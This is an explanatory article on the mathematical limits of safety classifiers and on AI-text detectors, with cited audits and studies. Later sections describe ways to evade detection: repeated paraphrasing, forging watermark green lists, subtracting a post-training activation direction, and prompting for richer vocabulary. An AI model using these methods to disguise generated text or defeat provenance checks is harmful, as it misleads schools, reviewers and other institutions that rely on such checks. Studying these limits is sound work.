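# Limits on safety classifiers whose inputs lack the relevant information

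## How information in the input limits a classifier

A safety classifier takes an input and returns a label or score, which a company, school or public body then acts on. Some classifiers sort essays into human-written and AI-written, chatbot requests into benign and malicious, or users into adults and minors. The input is everything the classifier receives about a case. An essay detector, for example, receives the text of the essay but no record of how the student wrote it. A better model or a larger training set may help a classifier that does badly, but neither will help if the input contains no information that distinguishes the two kinds of case. The mathematics behind this limit is old and mostly short.

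### One sentence, two senders

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's statement of how its AI model Claude should behave, contains a thought experiment in which a thousand different people ask, "What common household chemicals can be combined to make a dangerous gas?" Some may want to hurt somebody, but most are probably curious or asking for safety reasons.

Suppose a curious sender and a dangerous one type the same sentence. A classifier that reads only the sentence has to treat them alike, so it mislabels the curious sender if it returns "malicious" and the dangerous one if it returns "benign". Two cases with exactly the same input and different correct labels form a *collision*. *Identifiability of Relational Queries in Multi-View Pretraining* (2026) proves the general theorem that any classifier that depends only on the input gets at least one member of a collision wrong, so its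 average error on the pair is at least one half. The proof is a few lines long, and the proof checker Lean has verified it. Randomizing the output doesn't reduce the average error, because a classifier that flags the sentence with probability p errs on the curious sender with probability p and on the dangerous sender with probability 1 − p, which averages to one half for every p.

A classifier that sees only the question has to treat everyone who sends it the same way. If five of a thousand senders mean harm, blocking the question is the wrong decision for 995 people, and answering it is the wrong decision for five. Anthropic accordingly describes Claude's decisions about how to respond as "more like policies than individual choices", and makes the policy depend on how much harm a response could do. Claude should decline some tasks even if only one sender in a million could use them to harm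 others, because the tasks are so dangerous. Other tasks are acceptable even if most senders have bad intentions, because they could do little damage.

School algebra offers a collision that is easier to put numbers on. In the example that Xu and Yu (2026), in *Probe Before You Preach*, work through, a pupil has to compute (−2)² and writes −4. The pupil may have read the expression as −(2²). Or the pupil may have mistaken the exponent for a multiplication and computed −2 × 2. A third possibility is that the pupil knows the rule and slipped. The best that any classifier can do with only the question and the answer is to name the likeliest cause, and its error rate on that input is then

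1 − (the probability of the likeliest cause, given the input).

If slips account for 20% of such answers and the two misunderstandings for 40% each, the lowest possible error rate is 60%. If one misunderstanding accounts for 95% of them, it is 5%.

A collision rules out perfect accuracy, but it does not by itself make a classifier useless. The loss in accuracy depends on how often colliding inputs occur and how evenly the labels divide among them. Measuring it requires looking at the whole population of inputs.

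### The lowest error that any classifier can reach

The *Bayes error* is the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach on a given input and population. It depends on how often each kind of case produces each possible input, not on any particular model. P₁(x) is the probability that a real target (such as a malicious request) produces the input x, and P₀(x) is the probability that a non-target does.

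The figures in the following table are invented. They describe a case where people ask about household gases in only three ways and half of the senders are malicious.

| What the message asks for | Share of malicious senders, P₁ | Share of benign senders, P₀ | Likelier source | Contribution to error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instructions for making a gas | 60% | 10% | Malicious | 5% |
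| Which chemicals make a dangerous gas | 30% | 30% | Tie | 15% |
| Which chemicals to keep apart | 10% | 60% | Benign | 5% |

With equal numbers on both sides, the best rule is to look at each input and choose the source that produces it more often. The rule errs only when the less likely source was at work. An input x therefore contributes half of the smaller of its two probabilities, where the half comes from the equal base rates. Adding up over all inputs gives

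lowest average error = ½ Σ min{P₁(x), P₀(x)},

which is 25% in the table.

The sum measures how much the two distributions overlap. Statisticians usually work with its complement, the *total variation distance* (TV), a number from 0 to 1 for how far apart two distributions are:

TV = ½ Σ |P₁(x) − P₀(x)|.

For any two numbers a and b, min{a, b} = ½(a + b − |a − b|). Applying this to every input and using the fact that each distribution adds up to 1 turns the overlap into 1 − TV, and so

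**lowest average error = ½(1 − TV).**

In the table the differences are 0.5, 0 and 0.5. TV is then 0.5, and the formula returns 25% again.

Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, derives the identity in this way for AI-text detection. Zero error requires TV = 1, which means that no text can occur under both sources. If TV = 0, the distributions are identical and no detector can do better than a coin toss. *Rethinking Visual Provenance* (2026), which concerns AI-made images, extends the result to randomized classifiers. It proves that they cannot beat the rule of choosing the likelier source, as long as their randomness carries no further information about the label. It also notes that even entirely different mechanisms in two sources do not by themselves guarantee any separation between their outputs.

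### What the limit means for true and false positives

Operators usually judge a safety classifier by the share of real targets it flags (the true positive rate) and the share of non-targets it wrongly flags (the false positive rate), rather than by its average error. Total variation distance limits these two rates as well.

A classifier that returns a yes or a no divides all possible inputs into those that it flags and those that it does not. Its true positive rate is the total of P₁(x) over the flagged inputs, and its false positive rate is the total of P₀(x) over the same inputs. The gap between the two rates is therefore the total of P₁(x) − P₀(x). To make it as large as possible, one flags exactly the inputs where P₁ is larger than P₀. Because both distributions add up to 1, the inputs with positive differences balance those with negative ones, and each side comes to half of the total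 absolute difference. That half is TV. Hence, for every classifier on the given input,

true positive rate − false positive rate ≤ TV.

Flagging only the requests for step-by-step instructions in the table gives 60% − 10% = 50%, which equals the limit. The argument does not depend on the base rate. *The Ceiling Is in the Channel* (Chowdhury, Jahan and colleagues, 2026), a study of clinical prediction, expresses the same fact using balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate. Its maximum is ½(1 + TV).

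This gives a quick check on a vendor's claim. A product can catch 95% of targets while wrongly flagging 5% of non-targets only if TV is at least 0.90 on the population in question. If the two groups overlap more than that, the claim is false or describes a different population.

The bound can also be generous. Suppose that the operator in the example tolerates a false positive rate of only 1%. The inequality allows a true positive rate of up to 51%. But the most telling message is only six times as common among malicious senders as among benign ones, so the best that any classifier can do at that setting is 6%. An auditor who cares about one strict threshold should therefore work out the limit at that threshold. (TV also caps the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen target scores above a randomly chosen non-target, and that bound has played a part in the dispute over AI-text detectors.)

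### Rare targets

The ½(1 − TV) formula assumes that targets and non-targets are equally common. For a base rate π, the share of real targets in the population, the same reasoning gives a Bayes error of

Σ min{π P₁(x), (1 − π) P₀(x)}.

This number can be very small just because malicious senders are rare. If 1% of the senders in the table are malicious, then 0.6% of all messages are requests for step-by-step instructions from malicious senders, and 9.9% are such requests from benign senders. All three messages are more likely to come from benign senders, so the classifier with the lowest error flags nobody. It is 99% accurate but catches no malicious senders. TV is still 0.5 because the two distributions have not changed. For rare targets, an error rate or accuracy figure is therefore close to meaningless without the true and false positive rates.

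A detector with good error rates can still mislead people who act on its flags, because most of those flags may be wrong when the targets are rare. Schnell gives the example of a detector that flags 95% of AI-generated essays (its sensitivity) and leaves 95% of human-written essays unflagged (its specificity). If 1% of 10,000 essays are AI-generated, the detector flags 95 of those 100 essays, but it also flags 495 of the 9,900 human-written ones, so only about 16% of its 590 flags are correct. If half of the 10,000 essays are AI-generated, it raises 4,750 correct flags and 250 false ones, so 95% of its flags are correct.

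For 95% of its flags to be correct at a base rate of 1%, the detector would have to cut its false positive rate from one in 20 to about one in 2,000 while still catching 95% of the targets. Whether it can do so again depends on how much the inputs from the two groups overlap. If the two groups never produced the same input, the ideal classifier would raise no false flags at any base rate. When they do overlap, a lower base rate makes a larger share of the flags false.

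### Processing cannot add information

Engineers rarely feed a classifier raw data. They resize images, compute features, summarise conversations, or let a language model reason at length before it answers. The *data processing inequality* limits what any of this can achieve. Let Y be the label, X the input and T anything computed from X, with or without the help of random numbers. Then

I(Y; T) ≤ I(Y; X),

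where I is the *mutual information*: the average amount, in bits, by which seeing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about the other. A bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The same holds for total variation distance, which cannot grow when one passes both distributions through the same process.

Processing can lose a lot of information, though, or none. If a program reduces each message in the table to its topic, all three become "household chemicals", TV falls from 0.5 to 0, and no later stage can recover the difference. Merging only the first two messages does not worsen the best yes-or-no decision, because the second message was equally common on both sides and TV stays at 0.5. *Rethinking Visual Provenance* includes the corresponding result for images, that resizing cannot reduce the lowest possible error.

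Xu and Yu apply the inequality to chain-of-thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before answering. If the model has only the pupil's question and answer, its reasoning adds no information about which misunderstanding the pupil had, however long it runs. This limits what any model can infer from the question and answer, but a model that falls short of the limit may well get closer to it by reasoning for longer, just as a doctor may read a scan better on a second look.

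The process has to be the same for both groups, and evaluators can easily break this condition. Chowdhury and colleagues note that a process that depends on the label can create apparent separation as well as destroy it. For example, if someone collects malicious messages from one website and benign ones from another, differences in formatting may separate the two sets very well, but that separation will vanish when the classifier goes into use.

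### Fano's inequality

Total variation distance settles the matter for two classes. With many classes, or where it is easier to count bits than to compare distributions, researchers often turn to *Fano's inequality*, which converts leftover uncertainty into a minimum error rate. For a label Y with M possible values and a classifier with error probability Pₑ,

H(Y | X) ≤ H₂(Pₑ) + Pₑ log₂(M − 1).

The left side is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the input is known. H₂(p) is the uncertainty of a coin flip that lands heads with probability p. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain the right side as two questions that would determine the true label after the classifier has guessed. The first is whether the guess is correct, which has uncertainty H₂(Pₑ). If the guess is wrong, which happens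 a fraction Pₑ of the time, the second is which of the remaining M − 1 labels is the true one.

They illustrate the use of the inequality with an observer who has n yes-or-no observations and has to pick out one of M equally likely hypotheses. The observations hold at most n bits, and it follows that

Pₑ ≥ 1 − (n + 1)/log₂ M.

If a platform uses four yes-or-no features to identify which of 1,024 equally likely account holders wrote a message, Fano's inequality gives an error rate of at least 1 − (4 + 1)/log₂ 1,024, or 50%. The actual error rate is more than 98%, because four features can separate only 16 groups and the platform can name only one account holder for each group. The bound from Fano's inequality is always valid, but it is often well below the actual error rate.

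With two classes this shortened form is useless, since its right side is never above zero. Scarlett and Cevher advise going back to the full inequality, whose last term disappears when M = 2. At equal base rates that leaves

H₂(Pₑ) ≥ 1 − I(Y; X).

In the table of messages, the input provides about 0.29 bits of information about the sender's intent, leaving 0.71 bits of uncertainty. A biased coin with that much uncertainty lands on its rarer side 19.6% of the time, and a classifier using this input can't have a lower error rate than that. The exact minimum error rate, calculated from total variation distance, was 25%.

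### Five things that "impossible" can mean

People who call a classification task impossible may have any of five situations in mind, and the remedies differ.

If the input carries no signal, then TV = 0, both groups produce every input equally often, and the classifier can only guess from the base rate. This is true of the thousand senders of the identical sentence. Showing that it is true of a whole population takes much more than finding one input that both groups send, because the groups can share a few inputs and differ on nearly all the rest.

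A partial signal, with TV between 0 and 1, is far more common. Some error is then unavoidable, but the classifier may still be useful. Chowdhury and colleagues analyse a simple case in which a fraction α of inputs is unrelated to the label. If the remaining inputs have a total variation distance of τ, the whole population has (1 − α)τ. For example, if 30% of messages are greetings that both groups send equally often, and the rest separate the groups perfectly, TV is 0.70 and the lowest average error is 15%. The share of uninformative messages cannot be inferred from the highest possible balanced accuracy alone. A maximum of 85% is consistent with any share from zero to 30%, because weaker separation in the other messages has the same effect as more greetings.

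A signal may also be fully present in the input but too hard to compute. Encryption is the standard example. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) compares a plain text with the same text encrypted using RSA. Somebody with unlimited computing power could work out either version from the other, so both have the same mutual information with any label. In practice, a language model that predicts the label well from the plain text can predict almost nothing about it from the encrypted text. The paper defines usable information relative to a set of models that the observer can run, as the improvement in prediction that the best model in the set gains from seeing the input. Processing can add usable information, as decryption does. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, which applies to mutual information and so assumes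 an observer with unlimited computing power. Two distributions that differ, but that no feasible amount of computing can tell apart, are *computationally indistinguishable*. This limit depends on assumptions about how hard a problem is, and a leaked key or a faster algorithm can remove it.

In other cases the input contains usable information that no classifier has yet learned to use. Chowdhury and colleagues simulated data in which a circular boundary separated the two classes. Flexible models came close to the known limit, while logistic regression, which draws straight boundaries, stayed below it. The researchers found a similar gap when they predicted diabetes from a telephone survey of 253,680 Americans. A small neural network reached a balanced accuracy of 0.579, and gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees, reached 0.752. They estimated the limit at 0.752 as well, though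 estimating such a limit from data has pitfalls. The neural network did pick up some of the signal, with an AUROC of 0.818 against 0.830 for boosting, so much of its shortfall in balanced accuracy came from where it set the threshold between yes and no. One failed classifier, or even many, is weak evidence about what the input contains, since somebody who had tried only the neural network and looked only at its decisions might have concluded that the survey answers were nearly worthless.

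Finally, the label itself may be undefined. Schnell asks what "AI-written" should mean when one writer drafts an essay alone and has an AI system correct the grammar, while another takes an outline from the system and writes every sentence. Whoever labels the data applies a rule g that turns a text's full production history Z into a label, Y = g(Z). Until someone chooses g, there is no correct answer and error rates have no meaning. If two vendors choose different rules, their error rates apply to different tasks. More data and faster computers can't solve this problem, because someone has to decide what the label is for before anyone can ask how much of it the input reveals.

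### Adding to the input

Each limit above applies to a particular input. Adding information to that input may improve the limit but cannot worsen it, because the ideal classifier can ignore the addition. Chowdhury and colleagues measured this effect in 10,219 adults from a US health survey, using a blood test result in the diabetic range as the target. The estimated maximum balanced accuracy was 0.711 with questionnaire answers alone and 0.715 with physical and laboratory measurements alone (excluding anything related to blood sugar). It rose to 0.762 with both, since each source contained information that the other lacked.

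At a fixed base rate, adding information to a classifier's input lowers the Bayes error (the lowest possible error rate for that input) only if the information changes the best decision in some cases. Evidence that raises the probability of malice from 1% to 10% leaves "benign" as the more likely label, so it does not lower the Bayes error. An operator can still use that evidence to decide which cases a person should review first.

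Sometimes the best addition to a classifier's input is a question and its answer. A detector that receives a finished essay has only the text, whereas an instructor, as Schnell observes, can ask the student to restate an argument or apply it to a new example, and can choose each question based on the last answer. The instructor wants questions that maximize the total variation distance between the two distributions of answers. Xu and Yu show that (−2)³ would be a poor follow-up for the pupil who wrote −4, because a pupil who knows the rule and one who misreads the sign would both answer −8. A better follow-up is (−3)², for which the correct rule gives 9, the misread sign gives −9, and the mistaken multiplication gives −6.

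## Human-written and AI-written text

AI-text detectors take a finished text and judge whether a person or a language model wrote it. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) derived an upper limit on the accuracy of any such detector and argued that the limit would fall as language models improved. The limit is correct, but the prediction has so far failed for the ordinary output of commercial models, which the best detectors of 2025 and 2026 recognize almost without error. The prediction holds up better for text that someone has tried to disguise. These results concern texts written entirely by a person or entirely by a model.

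### A ceiling on every detector

Sadasivan and colleagues compare two distributions over all possible texts, one for human writing and one for AI writing. They prove that every detector satisfies

**AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − ½TV².**

The proof uses only the earlier limit on true and false positives. A detector gives each text a score, and its operator flags every text that scores above some threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both the true positive rate and the false positive rate. The AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for all thresholds.

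The true positive rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most TV, and it can never exceed 1. The curve therefore cannot rise above a line that starts at height TV, climbs at 45 degrees and goes flat when it reaches 1. This line cuts a triangle off the top left corner of the unit square. Two of the triangle's sides have length 1 − TV, so its area is ½(1 − TV)². The area under the line is 1 − ½(1 − TV)², which expands to the formula above.

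| TV | Highest AUROC that the theorem allows | AUROC that the best detector is sure to reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 0.95 |

The last column gives the AUROC of the best yes-or-no rule. That rule's true and false positive rates differ by exactly TV, so its AUROC is ½(1 + TV). A finer score can only improve on this. The best detector's AUROC lies between the values in the two columns. In the earlier table of messages about household gases, where TV was 0.5, the best possible ranking has an AUROC of 0.825.

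A detector can also have a high AUROC and still make many errors. An AUROC of 0.9 requires a TV of only about 0.55, and at that TV even the best detector has an average error above 22%. Sadasivan and colleagues say a plagiarism checker should wrongly flag fewer than 1% of human texts and catch more than 90% of AI texts. Meeting both targets requires a TV of at least 0.89.

### An assumption about better models

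The theorem is not specific to language. Using it to make a forecast about AI text requires the further assumption that more advanced models imitate human writing more closely, so that TV shrinks. Sadasivan and colleagues state this assumption openly and support it with two experiments, but they concede that the TV between real text distributions is extremely hard to estimate.

In a toy language with known exact probabilities, larger neural networks came closer to the true distribution than smaller ones. The researchers then compared text from four sizes of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, with real web text. To make the counting feasible, they sorted tokens (words or pieces of words) into five groups and compared only the sequences of groups. The estimated total variation (TV) distance fell with each increase in model size.

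However, sorting tokens into groups can reduce the total variation (TV) distance but cannot increase it. The true distances were therefore probably larger than the estimates, and they may not have fallen when the estimates did. OpenAI had also trained GPT-2 only to predict text, whereas companies train today's chatbots further to give helpful and polished answers. The forecast was wrong largely because of that extra training.

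The paper's other evidence came from attacks in which a second language model paraphrased AI-written passages of about 300 tokens up to five times. This cut the AUROC of detectors that rely on a language model's word probabilities from 96.5% to 25.2%. Paraphrasing also reduced the text's quality somewhat; human raters judged that about 70% of one paraphraser's versions preserved the content well. But an AUROC of 25.2% is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the detectors still separated the two groups but ranked them in the wrong order. Reversing their scores would give 74.8%, so the paraphrased passages still differed measurably from human writing. The reversed detectors would be of little practical use, because they would fail on AI text that nobody had paraphrased.

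### More text, more evidence

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) accepted the theorem but disputed the pessimistic conclusion drawn from it. The TV in the formula is for one observation, such as a sentence or a post, but a detector often receives many. If the observations are independent and the two sources differ even slightly, the TV between whole collections rises towards 1 as observations accumulate.

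Suppose 55% of AI-written sentences and 45% of human-written sentences have some stylistic feature. For one sentence, the total variation distance (TV) is 0.1, and the best possible rule, which is to label the sentence AI-written if it has the feature, is wrong 45% of the time. For 100 independent sentences, the best rule is to label the text AI-written if more than half of them have the feature. The expected counts are 55 for AI text and 45 for human text, and each count typically varies by about five in either direction, so the error falls to about 16%. With 500 sentences, the expected counts are 275 and 225, the typical variation is about 11, and the error is about 1%.

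Chakraborty and colleagues put the number of observations needed for an AUROC of ε at the order of

(1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − ε)).

A source that is ten times closer to human writing therefore requires 100 times as much text for the same error. If the feature occurred in 50.5% of AI sentences and 49.5% of human ones, reaching an error of 16% would take 10,000 sentences, more than most novels contain. Other signals require less text. If a tenth of AI sentences contained a phrase that no human ever used, TV would again be 0.1 on one sentence, but 50 independent sentences would reduce the lowest possible error to about 0.3%.

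The argument is weaker for real documents, whose sentences are not independent. Chakraborty and colleagues cover one kind of dependence. They divide a text into groups of related sentences, such as passages on one topic, and assume that each sentence depends partly on the average of the earlier ones in its group. The amount of text required rises with the size of the groups and the strength of the dependence but stays finite.

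Some dependence, however, runs through a whole document because one author wrote all of it. Suppose each author has a personal rate for the feature. Human rates average 45% and AI rates average 55%, and both vary from document to document with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. A longer text gives a more precise estimate of the document's own rate, but a rate of 52% is common in both populations. If the rates follow a bell curve, the lowest achievable error stays above about 37%, however long the text is. The same applies to the posts of a single social media account, the example Chakraborty and colleagues use, because they share one author's habits.

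Their experiments support the general direction of the argument. On news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs, the AUROC of existing detectors rose from around 50% to 90% as the passages got longer. Paraphrasing lowered performance by about 15%, but performance still improved with length. Giving a simple classifier two samples from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 73% to 97%, which looks too good. For bell-shaped scores, a second independent sample should raise 73% to only about 81%, so part of the gain probably came from the way they rebuilt their training data into pairs.

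### What detectors achieved in 2025 and 2026

Tests of real detectors can settle part of the dispute, because one good detector is enough to show that a signal exists. The gap between a detector's true and false positive rates can never exceed TV, so a measured gap gives a lower bound on TV for the texts in the test, apart from sampling error.

The largest recent check on false positives comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a study of how much of the web is AI-generated. It used pages from web crawls made between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so people had almost certainly written them. The researchers drew 670 random pages from each of 30 crawls and ran up to 750 words of each through Pangram 4, a commercial detector. Pangram flagged 2 of the 20,100 pages, or 0.01%. Allowing for chance, its false positive rate on pages like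 these is very probably below 0.04%.

The same company's smaller, openly released detector flagged 1,593 of those 20,100 pages, almost 8%. Much of the apparent overlap between human and AI web pages in its results therefore came from the detector itself.

Figures from Visokay and colleagues imply that Pangram 4 missed about 13% of the AI texts in RAID, a benchmark of texts mostly from 2023-era models. Pangram 4 caught 64% of the texts that the open detector missed, so many of those texts were still detectable. On a collection of AI texts in languages other than English, Pangram 4 caught 71%, the open detector 36%, and an older type of classifier 0.5%. These rates can't be compared directly with the 0.01%, because the AI texts and the web pages come from different populations.

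Epoch AI, a research organization, tested both kinds of error on matched material in 2026. Its human sample was 495 passages of about 500 words each, written by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists and published before 2022. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the AI passages under two conditions. In the first, a model received a plain request such as "Write a short story about a lost dog". In the second, it received five passages by one of the 99 writers and was asked to write something new in the same style. Each condition produced 297 passages.

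| Detector | Human passages flagged | Plain AI passages missed | Imitations missed | Scientific imitations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0.3% | 18% | 29% |

Pangram made no errors on the human passages or the plain AI passages, so TV is close to 1 for this material. A 500-word passage has about 25 sentences of 20 words each. The feature in the earlier example, which occurs in 55% of AI sentences and 45% of human ones, would give an error of 31% on 25 independent sentences. For an error of 1%, it would have to occur in roughly 72% of AI sentences and 28% of human ones. The ordinary style of these models was therefore very different from human style.

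Imitation narrowed the distance between AI-written and human-written text, especially in scientific prose, where Pangram missed 16 of 33 imitations by Gemini. Pangram missed 10% of all imitations, or 6% without the "mixed" verdicts that Epoch counted as misses. Even the 10% miss rate suggests a total variation distance (TV) of around 0.9 between the human passages and the imitations. The models used only five sample passages and one prompt, so a more determined imitator might do better.

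An earlier audit found a similar pattern for plain AI text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), of the University of Chicago, matched human texts in six genres, from news to restaurant reviews, with the output of four leading models, for a total of 1,992 passages. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary of their work, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), reports that Pangram's false positive and false negative rates were essentially zero on medium and long passages. Jabarian and Imas also found that if an institution set a maximum false positive rate of 0.5% in advance, only Pangram among the detectors tested would stay within the limit and still detect AI text accurately.

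The most critical of the recent studies is *AI Wrote My Paper and All I Got Was This False Negative*, which Seth Layton, Patrick Traynor and two colleagues presented at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. According to the University of Florida's *Watching the detectors* (2026), they collected about 6,000 papers submitted to leading security conferences before ChatGPT's release, had language models write a counterpart to each, and tested the five most popular commercial detectors on both sets. False positive rates ranged from 0.05% to 68.6%, and false negative rates from 0.3% to 99.6%. The researchers called the detectors "poorly suited for deployment in academic or high-stakes contexts".

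Those ranges show how much the products differ, and a university that buys the wrong one will get terrible results. They are consistent with the other audits, because two of the five detectors performed well. More seriously, performance fell sharply when the researchers asked the language models to use more complex vocabulary, a request a student can make in one sentence. The experiment does not show whether the new text was more like human writing or only less like the examples the companies used to train their detectors. In the second case, retraining could restore the detectors' performance.

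All of these tests rely on human text from before ChatGPT, because nobody can be sure that later text is human-written. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 14.9% of academic abstracts from 2023 to 2025 and GPTZero flagged 8.9%, with much higher rates outside science and engineering. Nobody recorded how the researchers wrote their abstracts, so it is unknown how many of these flags are false. People who read AI text every day may also have adopted some of its style. If so, the false positive rate on old web pages underestimates the rate on new ones.

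### Where the detectable style comes from

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. They first train a *base model* to predict the next token in a huge collection of mostly human text. In *post-training*, they train it further to follow instructions and give answers that human raters prefer. The assumption that better models write more like people fits the first stage well, because prediction rewards a model for matching the distribution of human text, but post-training has other goals.

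In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared a base model with its post-trained version by having both continue the same openings of human texts. The texts were scientific abstracts, fiction, opinion pieces, college essays and news articles. The researchers kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human original, so that length would not reveal which text was human. They also filtered out broken or repetitive base-model output, which might otherwise have passed as human only because it was strange.

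Pangram flagged 98.5% of the continuations by post-trained models and 9.2% of those by base models. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. In all five kinds of text, post-trained models also reproduced fewer and shorter word sequences from a large collection of older, mostly human writing than base models did. Most of what these detectors pick up is therefore an assistant's writing style, which post-training adds or strengthens. Companies train their detectors mainly to recognize the text that people actually encounter, and a detector built for base models might do better, so the low rates for base models do not show that their output is indistinguishable from human writing.

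Anand and colleagues then tried to remove the style. A language model represents each token and its context as a long list of numbers, called an activation. The researchers averaged the post-trained model's activations over 25 examples, did the same for the base model, and took the difference between the averages as the direction that post-training had added. While the post-trained model wrote new text, they subtracted the part of each activation that lay along that direction, which requires no retraining.

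Removing the direction lowered the share of texts that Pangram flagged by 73 to 98 percentage points for 8 of 11 models. Two other detectors, which were not used to choose the direction, also flagged less text from every model. Removing random directions had no such effect, and the altered text remained relevant and coherent. But for two models, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Tulu-3-8B-RLVR, Pangram's rate fell by less than six points, so one direction evidently does not hold the whole signal in every model.

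The 2023 theorem is consistent with all of this. The total variation distance between human and AI text stayed large because companies were not trying to reduce it. Anyone who can run an open model can now remove much of the signal that current detectors use, and anyone with a chatbot can ask it to imitate a particular author. Nobody has yet shown how far such methods can reduce the distance. A detector trained on the altered text might find traces that Pangram was not trained to detect.

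### Non-native writers and the many kinds of human writing

The best-known evidence against AI-text detectors comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023), which dates from the first months after ChatGPT's release. Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays written by non-native speakers for the TOEFL, an English proficiency exam. Schnell reports that the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written on average. Of the 91 essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 were flagged by all seven.

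Liang and colleagues traced much of the problem to *perplexity*, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Perplexity tends to be low in AI text, because models favour likely words, and in the writing of people with a smaller vocabulary. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the same essays, the average false positive rate fell to 11.6%, so the essays were less likely to be flagged as AI-written after AI had edited them. Three years later, the University of Florida team found that richer vocabulary also helped AI text escape detection.

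The 61.3% figure comes from seven detectors from early 2023 and is not a reliable estimate for current products. Later work shows that detectors can avoid this bias. Schnell cites Jiang and colleagues (2024), who built detectors specifically for essays from the Graduate Record Examination, a graduate school admissions test. Their detectors separated human from ChatGPT essays almost perfectly and showed no bias against non-native writers.

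These results differ partly because the human texts differ. The formulas above use a single distribution of human writing, but Schnell argues that there isn't one. A schoolchild in an exam, a lawyer, a novelist on a fifteenth draft and a scientist writing in a second language produce very different texts. AI writing also varies with the model, the prompt and the settings. A general-purpose detector must therefore distinguish many human distributions from many AI distributions, and it can't guarantee better accuracy across all of them than the most similar human and AI distributions allow.

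Visokay and colleagues set the threshold of the open Pangram detector so that it would flag 1% of human texts in a benchmark. On real web pages from before 2022, the same threshold flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The false positives clustered on particular websites, which suggests that the detector was reacting to page templates. Epoch also found differences between genres, with Originality.ai wrongly flagging 10% of the fiction passages but only 1% of the blog passages. However, an earlier test by the Authors Guild found that Originality.ai reliably recognized human texts, according to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* (2026).

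A low overall false positive rate can also hide a high rate for one group. If a detector wrongly flags 20% of the essays by a group that makes up 5% of a school's students, and never wrongly flags anyone else's, its overall false positive rate is 1%. An institution that wants to protect such students needs to measure the rate for each group separately, using test texts written by people like them.

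Visokay and colleagues report that in October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist wrote that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The story's author denies using AI, and the review had reached no conclusion at the time of their report. The relevant false positive rate is the one for polished literary fiction by comparable writers, not the one for ordinary web pages, however low that is.

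### Putting a signal into the text

The company that runs a language model can add a *watermark* to the model's text, a statistical pattern that readers do not notice but a detector with the right key can find. Detection then does not have to rely on the model's accidental style. In terms of the theorem, a watermark changes the AI distribution to make its TV from human writing large.

A common watermark design, which Sadasivan and colleagues describe, uses the preceding token and a secret key to sort the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The lists change from token to token, and the model picks green tokens more often than it otherwise would. To check a text, the detector reconstructs the lists and counts the green tokens. If half of the vocabulary is green each time, a human author who doesn't know the lists will use about 100 green tokens in a 200-token text. The probability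 of using 140 or more by chance is less than one in 100 million. In a test on news articles, a watermark of this kind let the detector catch 99.8% of AI texts with a false positive rate of 1%.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* that such a detector has to know how the model generated its random choices, which companies often keep secret. This information, called the key, is part of the detector's input, so a school that has only the essay can't run the test, even though the company that holds the key could run it on the same essay.

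Watermarks also have weaknesses. Sadasivan and colleagues cut the detection rate from 99.3% to 9.7% by repeatedly paraphrasing the text, again with 1% false positives. They forged a watermark by querying a watermarked model a million times to estimate its green lists for 181 common English words. A person could then use those estimates to write sentences that the detector attributed to the model. A user can also avoid detection by choosing a model without a watermark.

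## AI-polished and AI-generated text

Many rules let people use AI to polish their own writing but not to write for them. EMNLP 2025, a language technology conference, let peer reviewers use language models for paraphrasing and proofreading, but not for the content of a review. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) tests whether detectors that read the finished review can enforce such a rule.

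A rule that lets reviewers polish their writing with AI but not generate it depends on how a text was made, which the final wording may not reveal. Suppose a reviewer writes "experiments is good but they dont compare with old methods" and asks a chatbot to fix the English. It returns "The experiments are sound, but the paper lacks a comparison with earlier methods." Another reviewer uploads the paper unread, asks for a review, and gets the same sentence. The first reviewer followed the rule and the second broke it, so the two sentences form a collision, meaning identical inputs that need different labels. Whole reviews are very unlikely to match exactly, but a detector still has to judge which process produces a text like this one more often, and a heavily polished draft can look a lot like generated text.

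### A test on peer reviews

Saha and colleagues started with 3,499 human reviews from conferences held in 2017 or earlier. They had language models write new reviews of the same papers with different amounts of human help. For some, the model received the paper and the conference's guidelines, sometimes with general advice on reviewing. For others, it also received the key points of a human review and expanded them to about four times their length. To make polished reviews, the researchers gave the model a human review without the paper and told it to improve the language and preserve the content. They discarded any polished review more than 25% longer than the original.

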